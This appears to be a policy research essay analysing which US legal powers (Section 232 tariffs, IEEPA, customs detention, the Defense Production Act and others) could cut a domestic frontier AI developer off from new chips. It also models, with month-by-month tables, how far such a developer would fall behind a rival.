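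*Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a presidential proclamation from January, estimates that the United States consumes about a quarter of the world's chips and fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs. Those figures cover every kind of chip, so the share for AI accelerators may be quite different.

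Customs officers deal with the importer of record, the company legally responsible for the import. For an AI server, that may be the manufacturer, the chip designer or a cloud provider. A developer that rents servers from Amazon does not appear on the import paperwork, and Amazon may not yet have decided which customer will use the machine. To stop only the chips meant for that developer at the border, officials would have to make Amazon certify who will use each machine.

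### Tariffs and limits under Section 232

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president "adjust" imports of an article that threaten national security. The Commerce Department has 270 days to investigate and report, and the president then has 90 days to decide what to do. Commerce opened its chip investigation on 1 April 2025. It sent its findings to the president on 22 December, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*, and had not published them when he imposed a tariff on 14 January 2026. The process took 288 days, but the tariff took effect at 12:01 a.m. the next day.

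The tariff is 25 per cent and covers a small group of advanced chips and products that contain them. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act* lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X among the chips. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the targets as goods "not intended for use in the United States". That fits Trump's earlier statement that the government would take a quarter of the proceeds from H200 sales to China.

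The proclamation's duty does not apply to chips for US data centres, for repairs or replacements in the United States, or for American research. Chips for startups, the public sector and most other civilian uses are also exempt. The exemptions therefore cover the same shipments to American developers that a cut-off would have to stop.

Trump could issue another proclamation without the data-centre exemption, but the duty would then affect every developer. It also might not stop many purchases, because most buyers would pay it in a shortage. On a $30,000 chip the duty would be $7,500, which an owner could recover in about four and a half months by renting the chip out at the March 2026 rate for an H100.

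Officials could use the exemptions more selectively, to single out one developer. Importers may have to certify how they will use the chips, and the Commerce Secretary can exempt further uses that strengthen the American supply chain. Baker McKenzie (2026) noted that the proclamation did not explain how officials would apply the supply-chain exemption. Commerce might accept most importers' certificates but question those for one developer's servers. It judged individual companies' requests to import particular steel products free of the 2018 tariffs. But the proclamation exempts chips for US data centres outright and gives the secretary discretion only to add uses, so refusing to exempt one developer's data-centre chips would be hard to defend.

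A president can also use Section 232 to ban imports, as Jimmy Carter did with Iranian oil in 1979. Courts have mostly accepted broad uses of the law. In 1976 the Supreme Court allowed licence fees on imported oil. In 2021 a federal appeals court upheld Trump's decision to double the steel tariff for Turkey alone, though he had made it after the original deadlines.

Singling out an American buyer would be a much bigger step than singling out Turkey, because the statute concerns imports of an article, and a server is the same article whoever uses it. The January finding would also make this harder to justify. It describes AI chip imports as a threat when they do not help build the American technology supply chain, so officials would have to explain why a server threatens national security in one company's data centre but strengthens it in a competitor's.

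Section 232 may be more useful against the chipmakers. The proclamation describes a second phase with broader tariffs and an offset for companies that invest in American chip production. If the government set up that scheme, it could apply the offset generously or strictly to a supplier such as TSMC, which would give the supplier a reason to listen to requests about its customers.

### Emergency powers after the tariff ruling

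The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is faster because it requires no investigation. After declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, the president can block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. An order can take effect the same day and can name a single company, as many US sanctions do.

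In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The act still contains a separate power to prohibit imports, so a president may still be able to use it to block chip shipments. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* draws the same distinction between a tax and an absolute restriction.

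The president would have to show a foreign interest in the servers. That should be easy while a Taiwanese manufacturer owns them or is waiting for payment. It would be harder once Amazon had bought and paid for them, so an order would work best if it stopped the servers at the border.

The requirement of a foreign threat is a more serious obstacle. Redwood Research points out that presidents have read it broadly, and expects it to cover the danger of frontier AI leaving American control. But Redwood is discussing a developer that tries to move abroad. If a developer stays in California and quarrels with the Pentagon over contract terms, it is hard to see what foreign threat a chip ban would address. A president might cite foreign hackers who could steal the company's models, but those hackers threaten its rivals too.

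The government has used IEEPA against organisations inside the United States, mostly charities it suspected of financing terrorism. In February 2006 the Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, while it investigated suspected links to Hamas. A federal judge ruled that the freeze had violated the charity's constitutional rights, but not until August 2009, three and a half years later. A large developer would have better lawyers and could probably get a faster hearing, but IEEPA gives judges more reason to defer to the president than the procurement laws Hegseth used against Anthropic do.

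Besides cutting off resupply, a full asset freeze would stop the company from paying its staff and electricity bills. To apply slower pressure, the president would have to write a narrower order that prohibited only the import of accelerators for the company's use. Cloud providers would then have to prevent the company from using newly imported machines.

### Customs detention

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can hold a shipment while it decides whether the goods may enter. This needs no presidential order. But the Tariff Act sets deadlines:

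| Time after CBP receives the goods for examination | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5 working days | CBP must release the goods; otherwise they count as detained |
| Up to 5 more working days | CBP must tell the importer why it is holding them |
| 30 days | If CBP has made no decision, the law treats the goods as excluded, and the importer can protest |
| 60 days, if the importer protests at once | An unanswered protest counts as denied, and the importer can sue |

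The case goes to the Court of International Trade in New York. If CBP still has not made a decision, the court can order the goods released unless CBP shows a good reason for the delay. These deadlines do not apply when another agency makes the final decision on whether the goods may enter.

A developer that received no servers for sixty days would lose about 15 per cent of its share of the world's compute, because the total is growing 2.6-fold a year. It could recover most of that loss if the delayed servers then arrived together. But each shipment has its own deadline, so CBP could detain a new shipment on the day it released the previous one, and keep doing so until a court settled the underlying question.

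US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) needs a reason connected with the goods to hold a shipment. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021 provides a broad one. It presumes that anything with a part from China's Xinjiang region involves forced labour, and bans its import. An importer can avoid the ban by showing that its goods contain no such part, but a server has thousands of parts from hundreds of suppliers, and tracing them takes time. In October 2024 the Chinese drone maker DJI disclosed that CBP was holding some of its drones under this law. DJI denied using forced labour and called the matter a misunderstanding.

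DJI imports products under its own name, so officials could easily single out its shipments. A developer that rents its chips doesn't import them itself, and holding only the cloud servers meant for that developer would suggest that the forced labour concern was a pretext. American customs officers would also have to justify the hold in court after about two months, whereas China's could stop Nvidia chips for months on unpublished instructions.

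### Patent exclusion orders under Section 337

Section 337 of the Tariff Act lets the International Trade Commission, an independent agency, bar imports that infringe American patents. The patent's owner normally brings the case, which takes about a year and a half. The president then has 60 days to veto any import ban, and the losing side can appeal to a federal court.

These orders can block sales of very popular products. One briefly forced Apple to stop selling its newest watches in the United States in December 2023, and Apple later removed the disputed blood-oxygen feature. But an order against an Nvidia chip would apply to everyone who imported it, including the developer's rivals and the government's own suppliers.

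The law also limits when an order can block products that contain an infringing chip. In 2007 the commission barred imports of new phones that contained Qualcomm chips infringing a Broadcom patent. An appeals court overturned that part of the order the following year because Broadcom had not named the phone makers in its complaint. A patent owner that wanted to stop AI servers would therefore have to name the server makers too, or meet the stricter test for an order against all importers.

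Section 337 is the greatest threat to a developer whose chip nobody else uses, such as the one OpenAI has been designing with Broadcom. Even then, the government would need a patent owner willing to sue and a commission willing to ban the imports. The president can use his veto only to overturn an import ban.

### Why a domestic delivery is not an export

American export rules cover goods that leave the United States, goods under US control that move between two foreign countries, and goods that change users or uses within a foreign country. They also cover the release of technology to foreigners, which was the disputed basis for the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. A server shipped from Mexico to Virginia, or from Texas to Ohio, fits none of these categories. BIS could send Nvidia a letter requiring a licence to sell to Anthropic in Virginia, but those sales would not be exports.

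Nvidia could challenge such a letter, though it might prefer to comply. Congress exempted BIS's export decisions from the usual review of federal agency decisions, so a challenger generally has to show that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. An order about a domestic sale would be unusually vulnerable to the argument that BIS exceeded its powers.

A denial order, the measure that stopped ZTE, would have much less effect on an American developer. BIS can impose one as a penalty for breaking export rules. It can also issue a temporary order for up to 180 days, without hearing the company first, if it finds a violation is imminent. In June 2022 it issued temporary orders against three American companies it accused of sending satellite and rocket designs to China for 3D printing.

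An export denial order usually covers only exports from the United States. For ZTE, in China, that included every American part it used. A developer in Virginia under the same terms could still buy servers for use in Virginia, keep its installed chips and rent more from Amazon. It could not take part in sending controlled hardware or technology abroad, which would hurt its foreign offices and perhaps some of its foreign customers.

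A denial order could also disrupt repairs, because sending a failed board to a repair centre in Taiwan or Mexico is an export. The developer would need a repair shop in the United States, or Nvidia would have to replace the board from stock held there. At the failure rates seen so far, this would be more of a nuisance than a serious loss.

### Sites abroad and foreign chipmakers

Export controls apply fully to a developer's foreign data centres. BIS can require a licence for advanced chips going there, and the November 2026 rule already requires one for several countries unless the buyer qualifies as an American-headquartered company. BIS could take that exemption away from one developer. The developer could not easily avoid the controls by shipping its existing chips overseas, because that would also be an export. Redwood Research notes that smugglers often move chips in batches of a few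 thousand, while a frontier developer would have to move millions.

This would limit a developer's growth but leave most of its current compute unaffected. Redwood Research reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States, though it found no good estimates of where each developer's compute is.

The US government could also put pressure on the factories that make the chips. A rule on chips made with American tools, like the one that cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, would be hard to use against an American developer, because a shipment from Taiwan to the United States does not go to a foreign country. The rule might cover chips shipped from Taiwan to Mexico for assembly into servers, but Nvidia could have those servers built in Texas instead.

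Redwood Research suggests that the government could make a more direct threat by telling chipmakers to drop a customer or lose access to American equipment and software. Its scenario involves a developer abroad, but the threat would work the same way against one in the US. BIS already has some of this power over TSMC, whose Nanjing factory has needed a US licence for American equipment since the start of 2026.

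Carrying out the threat against TSMC's main factories would do the United States great harm, because those factories make chips for Nvidia, Apple and many American military suppliers. TSMC might still grant a small request to avoid a quarrel. But it sells most of its AI chips to Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, and may not know which developer will use them, so the request would have to go through those companies as well.

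### What Taiwan could do

Taiwan has its own export controls. Its trade ministry keeps a list of foreign organisations that Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply, and added Huawei and SMIC to it in June 2025. In September 2025 the ministry announced limits on chip exports to South Africa during a diplomatic dispute, then suspended them within days.

If Washington asked, Taiwan could add an American developer to the list or require exporters to state who would use each server. Listing the developer would mean publicly treating an American company like Huawei. Requiring exporters to name users would attract less attention, but Taiwanese factories usually sell to Nvidia, a server maker or a cloud provider, so their declarations might not identify a developer that rents the servers.

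Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons and much of its trade, so it would find a firm American request hard to refuse. It also wants American companies to see it as a reliable supplier, so it might ask for the request in writing to avoid the blame. That document would be useful evidence for the developer. American courts have no authority over Taiwanese permits, but they can review what American officials did to get one refused.

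### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the only law here that clearly covers deliveries inside the United States. Its text, in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the president require companies to fill orders he considers necessary for national defence before any others. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities as he sees fit for the same purpose.

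The president has delegated most of this authority. According to Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), the Commerce Secretary holds it for most industrial materials and services. The *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* sets out the procedures, and is run by Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls.

Suppose a chipmaker is due to deliver 100,000 accelerators in a quarter, including 25,000 for one developer, and the Pentagon places a priority order for 20,000. If the chipmaker spread the shortfall evenly, the developer would lose 5,000 chips, a fifth of its delivery, and its rivals would lose the same share. A priority order puts the Pentagon first, but the supplier still decides which other customers wait. The government would need an allocation order or a cooperative supplier to put the whole loss on one developer.

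The statute lets the president give priority to any "contracts or orders" that he thinks will promote national defence, not just the government's own purchases. In theory, he could give priority to one developer's chip orders because it serves the military, and a rival that was out of favour would stay permanently at the back of the queue.

Allocation is more precise, but the president must make two findings before using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The material must be scarce and essential to national defence, and the government must be unable to meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting the normal market. The statute requires these findings only for controls on the civilian market, although *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes them as a condition on all uses of the priority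 and allocation powers.

The scarcity finding would be easy to make in the 2026 shortage. The second finding would be harder if the military needed only a few thousand chips, since an ordinary priority order could supply them. But a president could make both findings quickly. In March 2020, five days after declaring the Covid emergency, Trump signed an order with a one-sentence finding that protective equipment and ventilators met the test.

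The condition refers only to "material", but the power also extends to services and facilities. Read literally, the act would let the government allocate rented compute without making either finding. For example, the government could require Amazon to reserve part of its cloud for defence work, leaving less to rent to a developer. A court might well reject this literal reading, but the act, unlike customs law, does refer to services.

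The act is much weaker outside the United States. Nvidia and TSMC's Arizona subsidiary would have to obey an order, but TSMC's factories in Taiwan would not have to. Nvidia could still comply by sending the chips it received to different customers. The act also protects companies from damages when obeying an order makes them break a contract, so the developer could not recover its losses from Nvidia.

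A developer could sue the government over an order that diverted its chips. It might argue that the order served no defence purpose or punished the company for its speech, as Anthropic successfully argued about Hegseth's ban. Judges tend to defer to the president on what the military needs, so an order that moved chips to a real defence project would be hard to overturn. The order would look like punishment if it took chips from the developer without sending them to anyone in particular.

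Presidents have used the priority power mostly to obtain goods. The government used it for vaccine supplies during the pandemic and for infant formula ingredients in 2022. Much recent activity under the act involves subsidies. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund that has paid for projects such as a gas pipeline and upgrades to coal plants. No president seems to have used the act to deny supplies to an American company.

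The government cannot use the act to take over a developer because Congress let the act's requisition power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the act in February 2026, he would have had to rely on its remaining priority and allocation powers.

The act was still in force on 5 December 2026. It had been due to expire on 30 September, but a stopgap spending law extended it to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). The House passed that law on 1 September and the president signed it the next day (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). On 3 December, senators were preparing to combine another stopgap with the annual defence policy bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Congress has extended the act through both kinds of law in the past year, so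 another extension is likely.

The Defense Production Act could still lapse briefly, as it did in October and November 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains that agencies could not give priority to new contracts during that lapse, though they could arguably place priority orders under contracts that already had priority. A government that had given contracts priority before a lapse might therefore keep some of its leverage.

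Congress may also narrow the act. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend it to 2031 but limit the priority and allocation powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This would add a step but rule out little, since presidents declare national emergencies fairly freely.

### The powers compared

The table assumes that the government wants to stop new chips for one developer and leave its competitors alone.

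| Power | Speed | Precision | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 232 | A day, using the existing chip finding; up to a year for a new case | Low: works by product, country or use | Low for a general tariff, high against one buyer |
| IEEPA import ban | A day | High: can name a company | High without a foreign threat |
| Customs detention | Days | Medium: picks out importers, not tenants | Rises after about 60 days |
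| Section 337 | About a year and a half | Low, except for a developer's own chip | Low, but needs a patent owner |
| Denial order | Days if temporary | High, but misses domestic deliveries | Low if the company broke export rules |
| Export licence requirement | Hours or days | High for sites abroad | High if BIS applies it to domestic sales |
| Defense Production Act priority | Days or weeks | Low: the supplier chooses who waits | Low for a real military need |
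| Defense Production Act allocation | Days or weeks | High | Medium to high; the act may lapse |

Of these laws, only IEEPA and the allocation power are both fast and precise enough, and neither has been used this way before. A cautious government would probably start with a weaker measure and rely on suppliers to withhold the chips.

The government would need suppliers' help most with chips already in the country. Import law gives officials little power over servers in American warehouses, cloud leases, or Nvidia's drivers and engineers. They would have to persuade Nvidia, the server makers and the cloud providers to serve the developer last or let its leases expire.

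jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, describes leaning on chip suppliers to rearrange their deliveries as the lightest way for a government to favour more compliant developers. It would be slow, because chip orders play out over months or years. The suppliers have reasons to cooperate all the same. Nvidia needs export licences, TSMC would like relief from future tariffs, and the cloud providers sell to the Pentagon. During a shortage they could also blame any delay on the shortage.

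Informal pressure has legal limits too. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone for their speech. The case involved a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop the National Rifle Association. A developer could similarly claim that officials had coerced its chip suppliers into punishing it for its speech, but it would need evidence of what officials had told them, and a supplier that depended on the government's goodwill might be reluctant to provide it.

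## A worked example of a US developer that gets no new chips for a year

Suppose a US developer gets no new chips for a year, either because the government found a lawful way to stop deliveries or because suppliers stopped them as a favour to the government. The developer and a rival each start with the equivalent of 1 million H100s. Over the year, 6 per cent of the developer's chips break, while the rival's stock grows 2.5-fold. The developer ends the year with the equivalent of 940,000 H100s, which is 38 per cent of the rival's compute.

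### Month by month

These inputs are illustrative. Six per cent is twice the middle rate from the failure studies, because the developer would probably lose spare parts and vendor support along with new chips. The rival's growth rate is close to the 2.6-fold that Epoch AI estimated for the world's whole stock, and is net of the rival's own breakages. After m months:

developer's stock = 1,000,000 × 0.94^(m/12)

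rival's stock = 1,000,000 × 2.5^(m/12)

| Month | Developer | Rival | Developer as a share of rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 995,000 | 1,079,000 | 92% |
| 2 | 990,000 | 1,165,000 | 85% |
| 3 | 985,000 | 1,257,000 | 78% |
| 4 | 980,000 | 1,357,000 | 72% |
| 5 | 975,000 | 1,465,000 | 67% |
| 6 | 970,000 | 1,581,000 | 61% |
| 7 | 965,000 | 1,707,000 | 57% |
| 8 | 960,000 | 1,842,000 | 52% |
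| 9 | 955,000 | 1,988,000 | 48% |
| 10 | 950,000 | 2,146,000 | 44% |
| 11 | 945,000 | 2,316,000 | 41% |
| 12 | 940,000 | 2,500,000 | 38% |

The developer loses 60,000 chips and the rival gains 1.5 million. If none of the developer's chips broke, it would still end the year at 40 per cent, so breakage explains only about 2 of the 62 percentage points it loses.

The ratio falls fastest at the start, by 22 points in the first three months and 10 in the last three. Real deliveries are less steady than this. A new data centre can bring in hundreds of thousands of chips at once, and a rival might gain none for weeks between openings.

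The developer would fall further behind in its capacity to run AI agents. If the rival's capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year, as the world's recently did, the developer would end the year with about a fifth as much as the rival.

### Changing the inputs

Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Share of rival at six months | At twelve months | Developer's stock at twelve months |
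|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 38% | 940,000 |
| Attrition of 1% | 63% | 40% | 990,000 |
| Attrition of 9% | 60% | 36% | 910,000 |
| Rival grows twofold | 69% | 47% | 940,000 |
| Rival grows threefold | 56% | 31% | 940,000 |
| Half the normal deliveries still arrive | 81% | 69% | 1,720,000 |
| Three months of orders already delivered | 78% | 48% | 1,200,000 |
| Leases on a quarter of the chips end in month three | 46% | 28% | 705,000 |
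| Leases on half the chips end evenly over the year | 46% | 19% | 470,000 |

The attrition rate has little effect on the result, which depends much more on the rival's growth rate. Threefold growth is realistic for a leading developer. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending is growing at about that rate.

"Normal deliveries" here means the same number of chips as the rival receives. A developer that gets half of them ends the year with a stock halfway between the rival's and what it would have had under a complete cut-off. Under an order that lets half the chips through, the developer still loses 31 points, although its stock grows by almost three-quarters.

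If the developer has already received three months of orders, it keeps up with the rival while it installs those chips, then follows the original path of decline three months late.

Leases make the largest difference. In the month-three case, landlords use a 90-day cancellation clause like the one in Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX. The developer loses over four times as many chips that month as it would lose to breakage in a year. If half its chips are on leases that expire during the year, it ends the year with less than a fifth of the rival's compute.

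### Better algorithms

A developer with a fixed stock of chips can still improve, because better algorithms get more out of each chip. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. A model that takes a cluster 60 days to train would then take ten days a year later. If both companies improve at that rate, their stocks at the end of the year are worth, in H100-equivalents running the old algorithms:

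developer: 940,000 × 6 ≈ 5.6 million

rival: 2,500,000 × 6 = 15 million

The developer's effective compute has grown more than fivefold during the cut-off but is still only 38 per cent of its rival's. Customers would see a large improvement over the developer's old model, but they might still leave if they compared its new model with the rival's.

After a year without chips, the developer is a little over four months behind, because the rival's effective compute passed the same level, 5.6 million, in the eighth month. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given ability halves about every eight months. Using that older estimate, the delay is six months. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the delay because less of the rival's advance then comes from its extra chips. To match the rival without new chips, the developer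 would have to improve its algorithms 16-fold while the rival improved its own sixfold.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) supports giving algorithms this much weight. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in models' capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number. An H100's top 16-bit speed is about 990 trillion operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, a million H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about three days, and 100,000 would take about a month. The developer in the example could therefore keep training models of that size throughout the cut-off. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because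 researchers need it to test their ideas.

Some algorithms also work better at larger scale, and the developer would miss part of their benefit. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model for each word. It might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Davidson thinks the effect is small given how AI companies probably measure their progress. In this section's example, the two companies' training runs would differ in size by less than threefold, so this alone should put the developer at only a modest disadvantage.

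The calculation also assumes that both companies' algorithms improve equally fast. That is plausible if ideas spread between them through published papers or researchers changing jobs. If each company keeps its discoveries secret, the developer without new chips has to make its own with fewer chips for experiments.

### Automated research

AI models now do a good deal of AI research, which might let a developer make up for missing chips with more and better ideas. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace,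 and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

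Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much credit for the speed-up. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, but they need chips to run the tests. A company whose researchers become more productive therefore has a strong reason to give them more chips. After allowing for that, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the speed-up to AI. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli's objection concerns the compute used for experiments.

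Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to:

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

"Labour" covers both people and AI. In the cut-off example, suppose both companies have equal labour and devote the same share of their chips to research. After twelve months, the developer's research runs at 0.376^0.45, or 64 per cent, of the rival's pace. The developer would need 2.2 times the rival's labour to match that pace.

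If the rival's algorithms improve sixfold over the year and the developer cannot copy them, the developer's own algorithms improve about 4.3-fold. Its effective compute then reaches 4 million H100-equivalents, compared with the rival's 15 million, and it finishes about six months behind instead of four.

Automated researchers cannot easily fill the gap because they run on chips too. If AI did all the research, and each company's supply of AI labour grew or shrank with its stock of chips, the developer would lose both research labour and experiments. Its algorithms would improve only about threefold, leaving it seven months behind. A human research team doesn't shrink when chip deliveries stop, so the more of its research a developer automates, the more it depends on resupply to keep up.

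That dependence was probably still limited in 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research took about 12 per cent of Anthropic's AI research compute in one week of July. At that level, a developer could run many more AI researchers before they took much compute from its other work. An AI researcher that chose better experiments would also save chips, but the formula counts it only as extra labour.

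The acceleration could also compound, with each model helping to build the next one sooner. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation on this assumption leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. In such a period, a delay of four to seven months could decide which company reached superintelligence first. But the cut-off does the least harm in its first weeks, so a developer that was already close might still reach it.

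### What the developer could do

Anthropic's 2026 securities filings give a fair idea of a real developer's options. Stockpiling is the obvious one, and Anthropic could afford it. For the developer in the example, three months of deliveries would be about 275,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $8 billion even at the H100's 2023 price. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion. (An S-1 is the form a company files before selling shares to the public.)

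Getting the chips early would be difficult. In *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center*, Chen (2026) reports that Anthropic says in the filing that much of its capacity depends on a small group of chip and memory suppliers, mostly in East Asia. Its largest compute deals begin in 2026 and 2027, and Forlini reports that another $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity starts only between 2028 and 2031. In a shortage, the suppliers could bring little of that capacity forward.

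Moving compute from customers to research would help for a few months. According to Downing, less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill went on serving customers. If both companies in the example start with a third of their chips serving customers and the rest doing research, the developer could match the rival's research compute for five months by reassigning chips to research, after which it would have none left to serve customers. Kahn reports different figures from the same filing, with $2.4 billion spent on serving customers and $9.7 billion on research in six months. A split like that would shorten the period to less than three months.

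Moving chips from research to serving customers works for longer. A developer that stopped all research could triple its serving compute and match the rival's serving capacity for about 13 months. It would keep much of its revenue but have no new model to sell.

A state that wanted to slow AI development might be content with that outcome. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing the field in much this way. In its hypothetical example, a company cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute and uses 51 per cent to serve customers. But if the state wanted to force the developer to accept some other demand, steady sales would make the developer harder to pressure.

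The developer could also rent more chips, if their owners were free to rent to it. To stay at half the rival's compute, it would need about 310,000 extra H100-equivalents by the twelfth month, which would cost $6.4 billion a year at the March 2026 rent for an H100. Matching the rival would take 1.56 million extra and cost $32 billion a year. Anthropic already spends on compute at a rate close to $40 billion a year, so it could manage an extra $6.4 billion, but an extra $32 billion would nearly double its compute costs.

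Most of the capacity belongs to a few companies, though. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud purchases, at least $389.9 billion of it with Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI division. A government that won over those four companies could affect about four-fifths of the committed purchases.

Smaller landlords would be harder to find. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's November prospectus with its partners' filings and identified 18 relationships, only four of which appeared by name on both sides. Officials who relied on the prospectus alone would have missed the cloud company Akamai, to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion. The prospectus does not name Akamai, though Akamai disclosed the relationship in its own reports.

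A lawsuit could end the cut-off early, but winning would not restore the lost deliveries. Suppose a court lifts the order after six months, when the developer has 61 per cent of the rival's chip stock, and the two then receive equal numbers of new chips. The developer would reach 76 per cent six months later and 91 per cent a year after that. It would still have about 560,000 fewer H100-equivalents than the rival, but the shortfall would matter far less because both stocks would have grown so much. A short cut-off therefore does most of its damage while it lasts and in the year or so afterwards.

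The developer might also give in, as Anthropic partly did when it lost the use of its best models in June. Shareholders would probably press for that, but Anthropic is better protected from them than most companies. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the co-founders' holding company 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' returns against its stated purpose. Its leaders could therefore turn down a settlement that most investors wanted, at least while the company had the cash to keep going.

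### Moving abroad

A developer in another country could buy chips that don't pass through American ports, but Redwood Research argues that the executive branch could easily stop a US developer from relocating and probably would. Besides refusing export licences for the chips, it could use emergency economic powers, without asking Congress, to block the transfer of money and trained models.

A developer could not secretly prepare to move abroad, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know. Cloud providers, banks and shipping companies that helped would also face penalties. Once abroad, the developer would lose American banks and investors, and any foreign bank that wanted to do business in the United States would have to refuse it, so even paying salaries would be difficult. Redwood Research thinks the US government would still act against the developer if it moved to an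 allied country, perhaps by prosecuting its leaders and denying it particular American services to limit the diplomatic damage.

In this example, leaving the US without its chips would be a poor choice for the developer. If a tenth of its compute were already abroad, moving there would immediately leave it with 10 per cent of its rival's compute. If it stayed and got no new chips, it would take more than two years to fall that far. A developer that left would also need a new supply of chips, and Washington could threaten manufacturers that sold to it.

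Redwood Research's argument depends partly on political will, which Redwood infers from bipartisan support for keeping America's lead in AI. That inference is reasonable, though no frontier developer has yet tested it by trying to leave. The argument also applies to companies, not individual researchers. A government would find it much harder to stop researchers from quitting and taking their knowledge to jobs in other countries.

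### What it would cost the state

Some of a developer's suppliers have also lent it money. In a shortage, a chipmaker that loses a customer can sell the chips to someone else, but its loan to that customer is still at risk. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Broadcom would fund Anthropic's chip rent. Interest accrues at 9 per cent and compounds instead of coming due in cash, so $42 billion borrowed at the start would grow to almost $65 billion in five years. Broadcom would be relying on Anthropic's revenue years from now, which a cut-off would put at risk. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, so Anthropic could lose that money as well if a chip shortage caused it to miss them.

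Other companies are planning around Anthropic's spending. Forlini estimates the total commitments in its October filing at $542 billion to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz gives about $800 billion. The estimates differ partly because they treat chip leases differently. Anthropic said in the filing that it must expand its revenue rapidly to meet the commitments, which would be hard for a developer with no new chips. Landlords and lenders would then have reason to lobby for an end to the cut-off.

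The losses could spread to other AI companies. jhallard, who used to work at a frontier laboratory, imagines a government putting increasing pressure on one developer. Investors conclude that the same could happen to any AI developer, and the industry finds it harder to raise money. The developer can't meet its compute commitments, and the government ends up guaranteeing them because a default would hurt the big cloud companies. Meanwhile, customers and important researchers leave, so the government gains control of a company that is no longer at the frontier.

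This is a thought experiment that involves forcing the developer to retrain its model, which a chip cut-off would not do. Researchers who would quit over such an order might stay to help their company survive a shortage. But researchers also want chips for their experiments, and by the end of the year the rival could offer them more than twice as many. jhallard adds that automation may eventually make coercion easier, because a laboratory that needs fewer irreplaceable people loses less when some of them quit.

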